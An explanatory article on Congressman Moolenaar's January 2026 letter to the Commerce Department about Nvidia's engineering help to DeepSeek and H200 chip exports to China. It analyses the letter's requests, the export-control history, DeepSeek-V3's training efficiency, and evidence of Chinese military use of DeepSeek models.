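# Moolenaar's January 2026 letter to the Commerce Department on Nvidia, DeepSeek and AI chip exports to China

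## What was the letter, and what did it ask for?

On 28 January 2026 John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman from Michigan, wrote to US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the American chip maker Nvidia and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Moolenaar chairs the House Select Committee on Strategic Competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party (the Select Committee), to which Nvidia had given internal documents. He wrote that the documents showed Nvidia gave DeepSeek extensive engineering help in getting the most out of its chips (House Select Committee on China, 2026). He said this help enabled DeepSeek to become a leading AI developer, and that the Chinese military had since built DeepSeek's models into its own systems. He concluded that the Commerce Department should rigorously enforce the military restrictions on sales of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip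 that the department had opened to licensed sale in China thirteen days earlier.

DeepSeek became widely known in early 2025, when it released models that rivalled some of the best American ones but were developed with far less computing power. The release shook markets and fed fears in Washington that China could catch up despite American limits on chip sales, according to *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026), the Reuters story that broke the news of the letter. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone, including a Chinese military hospital, can download the trained parameters and run them without dealing with DeepSeek.

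Moolenaar did not accuse Nvidia of knowingly helping the Chinese military. He wrote that DeepSeek had looked like a civilian research lab, that it was not on any American blacklist, and that Nvidia treated it as an ordinary commercial partner. He reasoned that if the world's most valuable company could deal with a customer openly and in good faith and still not foresee military use, then an exporter's promise that its chips will stay out of military hands is worth little unless the government checks it. He blamed the difficulty of foreseeing military use on military-civil fusion, the Chinese state policy of sharing technology between civilian and military bodies, and on Chinese laws that require companies to cooperate with state intelligence.

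### The three requests

The first request concerned the H200 rule, which lets the Commerce Department consider licences for H200 sales to China case by case. Exporters must certify, among other things, that the chips are not for a military end user and that no military end user will have remote access to them, for example by renting time on them over a network. Moolenaar asked the department for guidance clarifying how it will apply these restrictions, including measures that reliably keep barred users from gaining "the type of access the PLA [People's Liberation Army, China's military] gained from DeepSeek".

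That phrase is hard to apply. Moolenaar's examples of military use are army hospitals and mobilisation planning units running DeepSeek's models. He gave no example of the army using DeepSeek's chips. Guidance that covered only who may hold an H200, or rent time on one, would therefore not address the military use he cited to justify it. To do that, the guidance would have to cover the use of models that a Chinese company trains on the chips. He named no specific measure, so Lutnick's department could respond with anything from a page of clarifications to conditions that few buyers could meet.

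Moolenaar wrote that rigorous enforcement is essential "even if such enforcement effectively prevents H200 exports to the PRC altogether". He also wrote that chip sales to supposedly non-military users in China will "inevitably" lead to a breach of the military restrictions. Together, the two statements come close to a ban through enforcement, because if every sale leads to a breach, no exporter can honestly sign the certificate and the department has nothing to approve. "Inevitably" is the weak point, since DeepSeek is only one company and its history shows that a seller acting in good faith can be wrong about a customer, but not that a seller will be wrong about all of them.

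Moolenaar's second request was mainly about the use of Chinese AI models inside the United States, not exports. He asked a different Commerce office, the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services (OICTS), to propose a rule at once on the risks of using these models, and named DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent as developers it should cover. He cited a security company's finding that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote less secure code when prompts touched on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. This argument does not depend on the contact between Nvidia's engineers and DeepSeek.

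Finally, Moolenaar asked for a briefing by 13 February 2026, sixteen days after the date of the letter. He wanted it to cover his recommendations and the department's plans for enforcing the H200 rule's safeguards.

### What Moolenaar left out

The new information in the letter comes from Nvidia documents about technical support, but neither recommendation mentions that support. Moolenaar did not ask Lutnick to require a licence for engineering help to Chinese AI companies, or to stop Nvidia's staff from giving it. He used the support as evidence that a supplier cannot tell where its products will end up. Unlike the January letter, his letter of 18 July 2025 about another Nvidia chip, also published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), included a request about services. In it, he asked to be told of any pending licence applications for goods or services that support the training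 of advanced AI models in China.

Moolenaar wrote that the H200 rule "rightly implements" safeguards on sales to China, and he did not ask the department to withdraw it. He questioned whether anyone would make those safeguards work.

Third, Moolenaar did not ask the Commerce Department to blacklist DeepSeek. The department keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and people it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and exporters need a licence to send them controlled goods. The H200 rule bars parties on that list from buying the chips or using them remotely, so a listing would have shut out DeepSeek itself more directly than any new guidance. Moolenaar mentioned blacklists only to explain why Nvidia had seen no reason for caution. He did not say that a listing would be insufficient, but the letter's reasoning suggests why he might have thought so. Companies are added to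 the list one at a time, and he complained that the next DeepSeek will also look civilian.

Accounts of the letter made these limits less clear. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported near the top of its story that Moolenaar "called for more export safeguards". The headline of *US lawmaker flags Nvidia tech use by China's PLA*, a wire story in The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, said he urged tighter chip export controls. Neither phrase is false, but each appeared beside an account of Nvidia's engineering help, and a reader could easily suppose that he wanted to restrict that help. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) also opened with the technical support.

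Further down, MeriTalk did list the requests, but it slightly changed the meaning of the first. It described that request as blocking barred users from the chips, whereas Moolenaar had written about the access the army gained from DeepSeek. The press office of the House Select Committee on China described the second request more loosely than Moolenaar had. In its 29 January notice, *Moolenaar* (2026), it wrote of "tighter restrictions" on Chinese models, but Moolenaar had asked for a proposed rule, which starts a process whose outcome was still undecided.

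### Who could make the Commerce Department act

Moolenaar chairs the House Select Committee on China, which the House re-established in January 2025 for the two years of the current Congress. The committee has no legislative authority, so other committees handle the bills. *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)*, a Congressional Research Service report (Hudiburg, 2025), describes its powers. It investigates, holds public hearings, and must report its findings and policy recommendations to the House by 31 December 2026. It can also issue subpoenas, which are binding orders to testify or produce documents, and the committee's *Rules of the Select Committee* allow the chair to issue them alone.

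Moolenaar could therefore compel Nvidia or officials to provide information, but he could not make the Commerce Department issue guidance, refuse a licence or write a rule. He signed the letter alone and did not threaten a subpoena in it. The committee's rules require a majority vote for formal reports but not for a letter from the chair, so the requests of 28 January are Moolenaar's own, and the committee's other members, Republican or Democratic, did not vote on them.

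The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, has the power to act on the first request. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that BIS keeps a list of controlled goods and technology, and that whether an exporter needs a licence depends on why the item is controlled and where it is going. Separate rules cover who will use the item and for what. BIS and other agencies review the exporter's application and approve or refuse it.

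The agencies decide licence applications under a stated review policy, which often settles the outcome before anyone applies. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse a licence unless the applicant shows an exceptional reason, and some lawyers describe the effect as a bar on exports. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application without that presumption. The H200 rule moved the H200 and similar chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau, but exporters still need a licence. In the text of the rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the change to add about 100 applications a year and kept the presumption of denial for any exporter that does not supply the required certificates.

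BIS issued that rule as a final rule, without public comment, because the 2018 act exempts export controls from the usual procedure. It could have tightened the rule just as quickly. The Commerce Department, to which Moolenaar was writing, largely controlled how common H200 sales became.

### The chips and the controls on them

The letter is about two Nvidia chips, the H800 that DeepSeek used and the H200 that Chinese companies might now buy. In October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of Nvidia's leading AI chips, the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with versions made for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Nvidia slowed the link through which chips exchange data to 400 gigabytes a second, which brought the new chips below the limit. That speed matters because training a large model takes many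 chips working together.

BIS closed this route a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), released on 17 October 2023, announced that link speed would no longer be used as a test. A chip would instead need a licence if it exceeded either the existing threshold for processing performance or a new one for performance density, which relates a chip's performance to its size. Nvidia (2023) told investors the same day that the H800, which it had until then sold lawfully in China, was among the chips affected. Nellis reported that the documents Moolenaar quoted describe Nvidia's activities in 2024, so the help to DeepSeek came when Nvidia could no longer freely ship H800s to China.

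Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, a cut-down H100 suited to inference, which means running a trained model. The US government allowed its export at first. Nvidia (2025) reported that on 9 April 2025 the government told the company it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, and that unsold stock and purchase commitments then cost it $4.5 billion in one quarter. In July Nvidia said it would apply to resume sales, and in August BIS approved them on terms that gave the government 15 percent of the proceeds.

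The H200 differs from both because Nvidia did not reduce its performance for China and sells it in the United States. It was Nvidia's second-best AI chip when President Donald Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved customers in China could buy it. In exchange, the government would take 25 percent, though Trump did not say of what. The government collects the money as an import tariff when the chips enter the United States from factories in Taiwan for a compulsory test before export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced the corresponding licensing policy on 13 January 2026, and the rule took effect on publication two days later.

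| Chip | What it is | Sale to China on 28 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H800 | Made for China, with a slower link between chips; DeepSeek used it | Under export controls since the October 2023 rules |
| H20 | Made for China, mainly for running trained models | Licence needed since April 2025; BIS approved sales in August 2025 |
| H200 | Made for the general market; stronger than the H800 | Licence needed; case-by-case review since 15 January 2026 |
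| Blackwell | A newer generation than the H200 | Barred |

### The committee's earlier moves

The Select Committee had investigated DeepSeek well before it saw Nvidia's documents. On 16 April 2025 Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, then the committee's senior Democrat, released a bipartisan report on the company. *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (House Select Committee on China, 2025) summarises the report's charges that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China, suppresses answers on topics such as Taiwan and human rights, unlawfully used American models in its training, and reportedly used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, some of which may have reached it in breach of export controls. Moolenaar repeated most of these charges in January 2026 as proof of DeepSeek's "true nature".

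A letter to Nvidia from both politicians accompanied the report. According to the law firm Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025), they asked for a list of customers in China and certain other Asian countries that had bought particular AI chips, for contracts with Chinese bodies under American restrictions, and for Nvidia's communications with DeepSeek, all by 30 April. The last request covered the kind of records that Moolenaar quoted nine months later. In April, they said they suspected that DeepSeek had obtained chips through loopholes or indirect channels. In January, he reported that Nvidia had openly helped a customer it had no public reason to refuse, a problem that better policing of smugglers would not address.

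The House Select Committee on China has at times claimed more influence over export policy than the dates support. Its July 2025 release, *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review*, says that the ban on the H20 closely followed the DeepSeek report. According to Nvidia, the government had imposed the H20 licence requirement a week before the report came out.

When Nvidia moved to resume H20 sales, Moolenaar objected in the letter of 18 July. He argued that the H20 should be compared with the chips China could make for itself in quantity, which it far surpassed, rather than with other American chips, which were stronger. He proposed that the department allow only chips slightly better than China's own, and asked for a briefing by 8 August. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* (2025) describes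 a plan he put forward later in July that went further. It included a threshold that would rise with Chinese capability and a cap on China's total AI computing power at 10 percent of America's. The letter of 28 January includes neither idea, and its requests on chips are much narrower.

Trump's H200 announcement drew three letters from Moolenaar in under seven weeks. In the first, dated 12 December and released by the House Select Committee on China (2025), he disputed the case for the decision. Press reports had said that the White House was impressed by a computing system from the Chinese company Huawei that performed as well as one of Nvidia's best. Moolenaar replied that Huawei needed more than five times as many chips to match that performance, and that critical components of its flagship chip came from Taiwan and South Korea. He asked to see the department's evidence by 15 January,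 which was also the day the H200 rule came into force.

Moolenaar had already changed his approach by 14 January. In a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026) that day, he praised the rule for requiring exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, but gave reasons to doubt that anyone could meet the requirement. The H200 uses a type of fast memory that Nvidia's Blackwell chips also need and that was in short supply worldwide. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, against a stock of about 700,000, so Nvidia would have to build the rest with memory that could otherwise have gone to American customers. This time he asked for a briefing by 25 January.

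In the letter of 28 January, Moolenaar again accepted the rule but argued that one of its conditions, this time the certificate on military use, might leave little or nothing to export if applied honestly. This let a Republican chairman who did not want to oppose a Republican president outright resist the sales, and it gave the department a reason to refuse licences under its own regulation. The emphasis had changed since December, when he wrote that total computing power, not the efficiency of each chip, would drive progress in AI. His main example in January was a company that had come close to the frontier by using inferior chips efficiently. The two positions are compatible, because a more efficient developer also gains more from each additional chip, but Moolenaar did not make that connection.

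## What do the Nvidia documents show about its help to DeepSeek?

Moolenaar based his account of DeepSeek's efficiency on a few short quotations from Nvidia's records. The quotations show that Nvidia's staff followed DeepSeek's work and wanted its models to run on Nvidia chips. They are weak evidence that Nvidia's engineers made training those models more efficient, because both quotations about training match sentences DeepSeek published about its own work in December 2024.

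### What Moolenaar quoted

In the letter, which the House Select Committee on China published, Moolenaar wrote that Nvidia's "technology development personnel" helped DeepSeek make major gains in training efficiency through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". He said Nvidia boasted in internal reporting that "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". DeepSeek-V3 is a general-purpose language model, and a GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour.

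His other quotations concern what Nvidia did with DeepSeek's finished models. Nvidia proposed "offering DeepSeek as an NVIDIA NIM", a packaged version that Nvidia supports and companies can install quickly. It also described using a second model, DeepSeek-R1, to write attention kernels, the small programs that carry out one step of a language model on a chip. Moolenaar also quoted Nvidia's explanation that it worked with DeepSeek "to promote the [AI] ecosystem flywheel and improve NVIDIA's products". The flywheel is the idea that popular models that run well on Nvidia's chips attract developers, who then buy more of the chips.

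Bloomberg dated the communications from June 2024 to May 2025, but Nellis wrote that the documents cover Nvidia's activities from 2024. Bloomberg's range fits the quotations better, because the Nvidia material on kernels calls R1 "open-source" and DeepSeek introduced R1 in January 2025, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models. If Bloomberg is right, Nvidia handed over some records after 30 April 2025, the deadline that Mintz reported for the committee's first request.

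Moolenaar published the letter without the Nvidia records it quotes. It has no exhibits, and its footnotes give no date, author or document number for any of the Nvidia quotations. The House Select Committee on China linked only to the letter in its notice the next day, and it is unclear whether the committee has released any of the records since. Readers therefore have only fragments of a few words each, joined by Moolenaar's own sentences. The statement that Nvidia's staff helped bring about the training gains is his paraphrase, and neither of the quoted fragments beside it mentions Nvidia.

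Both fragments appear word for word in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The sentence on GPU hours is in the abstract. The other phrase is in the introduction, where DeepSeek attributes its low training costs to "our optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". Moolenaar's quotation omits the word "our".

The record Nvidia gave the committee was probably an employee's summary of the paper, written for colleagues. The employee might instead have seen a draft, or even contributed to one, and a dated copy of the record would help settle this. On the public evidence, though, DeepSeek wrote the co-design phrase about itself. Bloomberg Law attributed the phrase to Nvidia and applied it to R1, which made the evidence of joint work look stronger than it is.

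### How DeepSeek fitted its model to the H800

DeepSeek used "co-design" to mean choosing a model's structure and software to suit chips it already had, rather than developing a product jointly with another company. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek staff on hardware lessons, reports that the slowed links between H800 chips within a server carry less than half the 900 gigabytes a second of Nvidia's H100. Much of DeepSeek's engineering went into working around those links.

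DeepSeek first reduced the amount of calculation. An ordinary, or dense, language model uses every parameter (a number the model learns in training) to process every token (a word or part of a word). V3 is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and one more that always runs. For each token, the model scores the 256 and activates the eight highest-scoring, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, about 5.5 percent.

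This arrangement fails if the model keeps using the same few experts, because the chips that hold them become overloaded while others sit idle. To prevent this, DeepSeek added a small adjustment to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowered the adjustment for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones.

DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This halves the memory each number uses and in theory doubles the speed of the main calculations. But 8-bit numbers are less precise, and one extreme value can distort the scale for all the numbers grouped with it. DeepSeek used small groups, so an extreme value affected few others, and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision.

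DeepSeek also found that Nvidia's H800 chip kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products, and the resulting error reached nearly 2 percent in one test. DeepSeek's software therefore moved the running totals to more precise 32-bit storage after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss (a measure of prediction error) with 8-bit numbers stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss with 16-bit numbers.

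The mixture of experts reduced calculation but increased communication between chips. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens had to travel between servers and back. Communication took about as long as calculation, so chips that did one after the other would have been idle half the time. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe, which feeds batches of text through the chips from both ends at once. While the chips calculate on one batch, they send and receive data for another.

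DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. The software sends a token once to each of those servers, over a network that carries about 50 gigabytes a second. Faster links inside the server, which carry about 160 gigabytes a second in one direction even on the H800, then pass it to the right chips. The method uses 20 of the chip's 132 processing units for communication, so those units cannot do training calculations.

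Moolenaar wrote that the efficiency gains undermined the bottlenecks that American export controls were meant to create. That holds no matter who did the work, since DeepSeek largely made up for the slow links with software. The controls still had some effect. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over 2,000.

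### What 2.788 million GPU hours amounts to

DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s. The training took 2,788,000 GPU hours, which is about 1,361 hours per chip, or 57 days. DeepSeek assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour, which makes the total cost $5.576 million. Most of the GPU hours, and therefore most of the cost, went to pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text.

| Stage of training | GPU hours | Days on 2,048 chips | Cost at $2 an hour |
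|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | 54.2 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text V3 can handle | 119,000 | 2.4 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, to improve its answers | 5,000 | 0.1 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | 56.7 | $5.576 million |

The number of hours is plausible. In a later comparison of network designs, Zhao and colleagues measured a training speed of about 273 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, which matches the table. Both figures come from DeepSeek, so the match is not independent confirmation.

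The dollar figure estimates what it would cost to rent the chips for one successful training run. It doesn't include the price of buying the chips or, as DeepSeek stated, the cost of earlier research and experiments, so it is not the full cost of developing the model. If DeepSeek had more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, as the committee said in April 2025, the cluster in this calculation held about 3 percent of them.

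Moolenaar wrote that V3 needed fewer GPU hours than American developers typically require, but he gave no American figure. According to Zhao and colleagues, training Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from the same period by the American company Meta, took 2,448 billion operations per token, almost ten times the 250 billion for V3. With the same amount of text and the same speed per chip as V3, a model like Llama would have needed about 26 million GPU hours, or nearly a year and a half on DeepSeek's cluster.

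These models date from 2024 and have long since been overtaken, so the comparison doesn't show what it takes to train a leading model now. The result also depends heavily on which model V3 is compared with. Qwen 72B, a smaller dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba, needed 394 billion operations per token, only about 1.6 times as many as V3. Still, DeepSeek reported that V3 outperformed other open models and came close to leading closed ones, so Moolenaar had good grounds for calling it efficient.

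### V3 and R1 are different models

Moolenaar introduced his quotations by writing that Nvidia's support allowed DeepSeek "to dramatically improve R1", but the training figures that follow are for V3. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) explains that DeepSeek used V3 as the base for R1. DeepSeek developed R1's reasoning largely through reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards.

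Help with V3 would therefore have benefited R1 indirectly, by reducing the GPU time needed to train the model it started from. But the 2.788 million GPU hours do not cover developing R1 itself. During V3's post-training, DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to teach V3 to reason, so some version of R1 already existed before V3 was finished. The three stages in DeepSeek's total do not include training that version.

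Nvidia could also have helped to improve R1 after its release, since the communications continued until May 2025 by Bloomberg's dates, but none of the quotations describes such work. Moolenaar had explained R1 differently in his July 2025 letter about the H20, writing that H20 chips "directly enabled" its development, according to the text from the House Select Committee on China. Both explanations could be partly true, because DeepSeek could have trained the base model on H800s and used H20s for later stages. His January letter did not mention the H20.

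### The packaged model and the kernel experiment

The proposal to offer DeepSeek as a NIM was already public when Moolenaar wrote, because Nvidia had launched the product a year earlier. TechPowerUp's *DeepSeek-R1 Goes Live on NVIDIA NIM* (2025) reported the launch on 31 January 2025. In a post on Nvidia's blog, *DeepSeek-R1 Now Live With NVIDIA NIM*, Pounds invited developers to try R1 on Nvidia's website and promised a version that companies could download and run on their own machines. Pounds wrote that one server with eight H200 chips could produce up to 3,872 tokens a second.

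By doing this, Nvidia was using a free and suddenly famous model to sell hardware. Reasoning models produce long answers, and Pounds argued that running R1 quickly takes many powerful chips with fast links between them. Nvidia has since stopped supporting the package, according to its catalogue page, *DeepSeek-R1*.

Moolenaar's claim that the package made DeepSeek's model easier to adopt around the world is fair. The package is evidence about the spread of Chinese models, which is relevant to his request for a rule on their use in the United States. Because Nvidia can only package a model that already exists, the package doesn't show anything about how DeepSeek trained V3.

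In the kernel experiment, Nvidia received help from DeepSeek's model. Its engineers used R1 to write code for Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia's public *Automating GPU Kernel Generation with DeepSeek-R1 and Inference Time Scaling* describes the work. An engineer gave R1 a written request for a kernel. R1 wrote the code, and a checking program on an H100 analysed it and gave R1 a new prompt based on the results. The engineers let this loop run for about 15 minutes per problem. On KernelBench, a test from Stanford University, it produced numerically correct code for all the basic problems and 96 percent of those at the next level.

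The post was public by 13 February 2025, when *DeepSeek-R1 Enhances GPU Kernel Generation with Inference Time Scaling* (Pinkston, 2025) reported it. The post's wording is very close to Moolenaar's quotation. The engineers set out to "automatically generate GPU attention kernels" without "any explicit programming". Moolenaar presented the experiment as part of embedding Chinese models in Nvidia's "development pipeline". Nvidia called it early results in a new area of research, and such an experiment falls short of a company depending on R1 for its products.

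### How much of the gain came from Nvidia?

Nvidia almost certainly gave DeepSeek some engineering help. Moolenaar had seen the records, and Nvidia's reply, as quoted by Nellis, addressed military use and did not deny the help. Such contact is also normal in the industry. Reuters' *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say* (2026) reported that DeepSeek broke with standard practice by withholding a later model, V4, from American chip makers before its release. Outlook Business' summary of that report, *DeepSeek Ditches Nvidia, AMD for V4 Launch*, added that DeepSeek had worked closely with Nvidia's engineers in the past.

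But the practice that Reuters described mainly helps a new model run well on widely used chips. Developers share the model shortly before release, when most or all of the training is over. The work can make the model faster and cheaper to use, but it cannot reduce the GPU hours already used for training. For Moolenaar's claim to hold, Nvidia must have helped earlier, with the training itself.

Nvidia had limited time to influence V3's design before training began. DeepSeek published the model's figures in December 2024, so a 57-day training run must have started by early November at the latest. Only about the first five months of the communications that Bloomberg dated could have affected the design. The basic design was older. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* notes that DeepSeek published its approach to mixture of experts in January 2024, and that Google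 had used the general technique in 2020. Nvidia's engineers could still have helped with the 8-bit arithmetic or the communication software during the summer and autumn of 2024.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* credits DeepSeek's own staff. In it, DeepSeek wrote that its engineers had built the training software "from the ground up", and the list of contributors names only its own team. Zhao and colleagues attribute the 8-bit training system to "deep collaboration between our infrastructure and algorithm teams". They also ask for changes to the hardware, including more precise addition of 8-bit products, because DeepSeek had needed to work around its imprecision. None of this rules out help from Nvidia, since a company has good reason to claim the credit for its own success and papers often leave out a supplier's support engineers.

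The paper's references show some of Nvidia's contribution. DeepSeek took the idea of moving running totals to more precise storage from CUTLASS, a code library that Nvidia publishes, and cited a January 2023 version. To reduce delays when running the finished model, it used a networking technique that Nvidia had described publicly in 2022. DeepSeek could not have trained V3 as it did without Nvidia's chips and software. But any developer could use these tools without speaking to an Nvidia engineer, so their use does not show what the private contact added.

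We can estimate a rough upper limit on Nvidia's contribution by giving it all the credit for the 8-bit arithmetic and for overlapping communication with calculation. Without the first, training would have taken up to twice as long, and without the second it might have doubled again. Pre-training would then have needed up to 10.7 million GPU hours instead of 2.7 million, at a notional cost of $21 million. That would have been a serious burden for DeepSeek, although still less than half of the 26 million hours estimated above for a model like Llama. Nvidia's engineers could therefore have done anything from making almost no difference on these two techniques to reducing the cost by a factor of four, and Moolenaar's quotations do not narrow the range.

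Moolenaar's own description of the help points towards the lower end. He called it "extensive", but also the "standard technical support" owed to a legitimate partner on no US blacklist. Both can be true if Nvidia gives every important customer a great deal of support, but then the support does not explain why DeepSeek did so much better than other customers with similar chips. This does not affect his larger argument about foreseeing military use, which does not depend on how much the help achieved.

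Dated messages in Nvidia's records could show whether its engineers discussed V3 before or during its training, and attached code could show whether they wrote parts of it, fixed faults or only pointed DeepSeek to public manuals. The most useful evidence would be a measurement of training speed before and after a change that Nvidia suggested, but Moolenaar quoted none. If a change had raised the speed from 200 billion to 273 billion tokens a day, for example, it would have cut pre-training from 74 days to 54.

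## Does China's military use DeepSeek, and does it need American chips?

Moolenaar argues for strict enforcement on the grounds that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek's models and that a seller cannot tell civilian buyers in China from military ones. There is reasonably good evidence that military hospitals and offices use the models. The evidence for command and cyber work consists mostly of requests to buy, and little of it shows DeepSeek itself supplying the military. Nvidia replied that China's military has enough Chinese chips. That may well be true, but it does not address Moolenaar's complaint about models that DeepSeek trained on American chips.

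### The letter's two sources

Moolenaar's source on hospitals and mobilisation offices was *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025), a short brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute in Washington. The brief draws on a South China Morning Post story of 23 March 2025 and on Chinese state media. Hospitals under the Central Theatre Command, which defends Beijing, had reportedly used DeepSeek to suggest treatment plans to military doctors and to plan data storage. A mobilisation office in Nanjing had issued a manual on using it for tasks such as planning evacuations. FDD wrote that battlefield use may be "a distant ambition". State media had made larger claims, such as that DeepSeek could help commanders follow a battle, but the Communist Party was promoting the company heavily at the time.

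The letter's claim about command and intelligence rests on *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. Cheung and Lau searched the military's procurement website and found dozens of notices over six months that explicitly asked for tools based on DeepSeek. The site carries about 25,000 notices a day, so these are a tiny share of what the military openly buys.

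Most of the study's material on command and intelligence comes from papers by Chinese military researchers, who describe what they would like to build. They "envision" DeepSeek working across the whole chain from reconnaissance to command. Specialists at the military's National University of Defense Technology argue that it could combine radar, satellite and drone data to help commanders in electronic warfare. Experts at the army's artillery and air defence academy are more doubtful. They wrote that R1 is too large for small unmanned vehicles, and that V3 reasons less well and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. They called V3 the more compact of the two, but the full versions are the same size, so they may have been thinking of cut-down versions.

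Cheung and Lau report some use of DeepSeek but call its adoption "nascent". Trials of some military systems had begun, and a senior aircraft designer who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters said his team was using DeepSeek. Police forces were testing it for surveillance but used it mostly to draft documents.

Moolenaar summarised the evidence fairly when he wrote that the military was adopting and testing DeepSeek tools for wider use in command and intelligence. Elsewhere he went further, describing DeepSeek as "now integrated" into military systems and writing that procurement records "confirm" the integration of its AI into military capabilities. A procurement notice can confirm that a unit wanted a system, and an award notice can confirm that a supplier agreed to provide it, but neither shows that the system works or that anyone uses it.

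### What later evidence adds

In October 2025 Reuters published a review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. It found a dozen military tenders that involved DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that could carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Reuters could not verify that result or establish whether companies had built all the products in the documents.

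Two sets of findings from 2026 are more specific about what the military wanted. In April, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), drew on thousands of procurement documents. In November, the Select Committee and the House Homeland Security Committee published a joint report on Chinese models, and IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) described the report's military findings.

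| Date of request | What the military asked for | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A cyber training range in Anhui province that works with DeepSeek and other models | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for electromagnetic and infrared modelling with DeepSeek and Qwen | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | A DeepSeek system for translation, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison | McFaul and Bresnick |
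| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system that would support work with DeepSeek and Qwen | IANS |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek and three other Chinese model families, running on a network with no internet connection | IANS |

McFaul and Bresnick also found requests for DeepSeek in a system to command groups of unmanned vehicles and in another for propaganda and "psychological attack". These requests go well beyond hospitals and support Moolenaar's statement that the military was interested in using DeepSeek for command and intelligence. McFaul and Bresnick's findings overlap with the joint report's. The report cites a 10 July notice for a cyber range capable of "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", and they quote the same two phrases from the Anhui notice, so both notices may belong to one project.

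The Chinese military's AI requests look more like experiments than a settled programme. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 of them from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and deadlines of a few months, and none was for a major weapons system. The requests mostly predate DeepSeek's fame, and the military may have become more ambitious since. But after seven months of investigation and classified briefings, the two House committees had not identified a live operation in which the military used DeepSeek, according to IANS.

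The evidence that hackers use DeepSeek is stronger. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported in August that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to write malicious software. "State-affiliated" covers more than the military, so this adds little to Moolenaar's claim about the PLA.

### Downloading a model or getting help from DeepSeek

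Because DeepSeek's models are open-weight, a military unit can download and run one without DeepSeek knowing. Cheung and Lau also describe contractors building the models into products they sell to the military. One of the largest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company from a coal-mining region, whose equipment runs mainly on Huawei processors. The May 2026 request also suggests that the military downloads the models, since a model on a network without internet access cannot send anything back to its developer.

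The PLA's use of a downloaded model reveals little about the model's developer. The security company Recorded Future judged in its report *Artificial Eyes* that China's military and defence industry had very likely adapted foreign language models as well as Chinese ones. If a download made a company a military supplier, some of those foreign developers would be too. Criminals can also use the models. In the foreword to their joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee cite public reports that an attacker who breached South Korean banks that autumn used a hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

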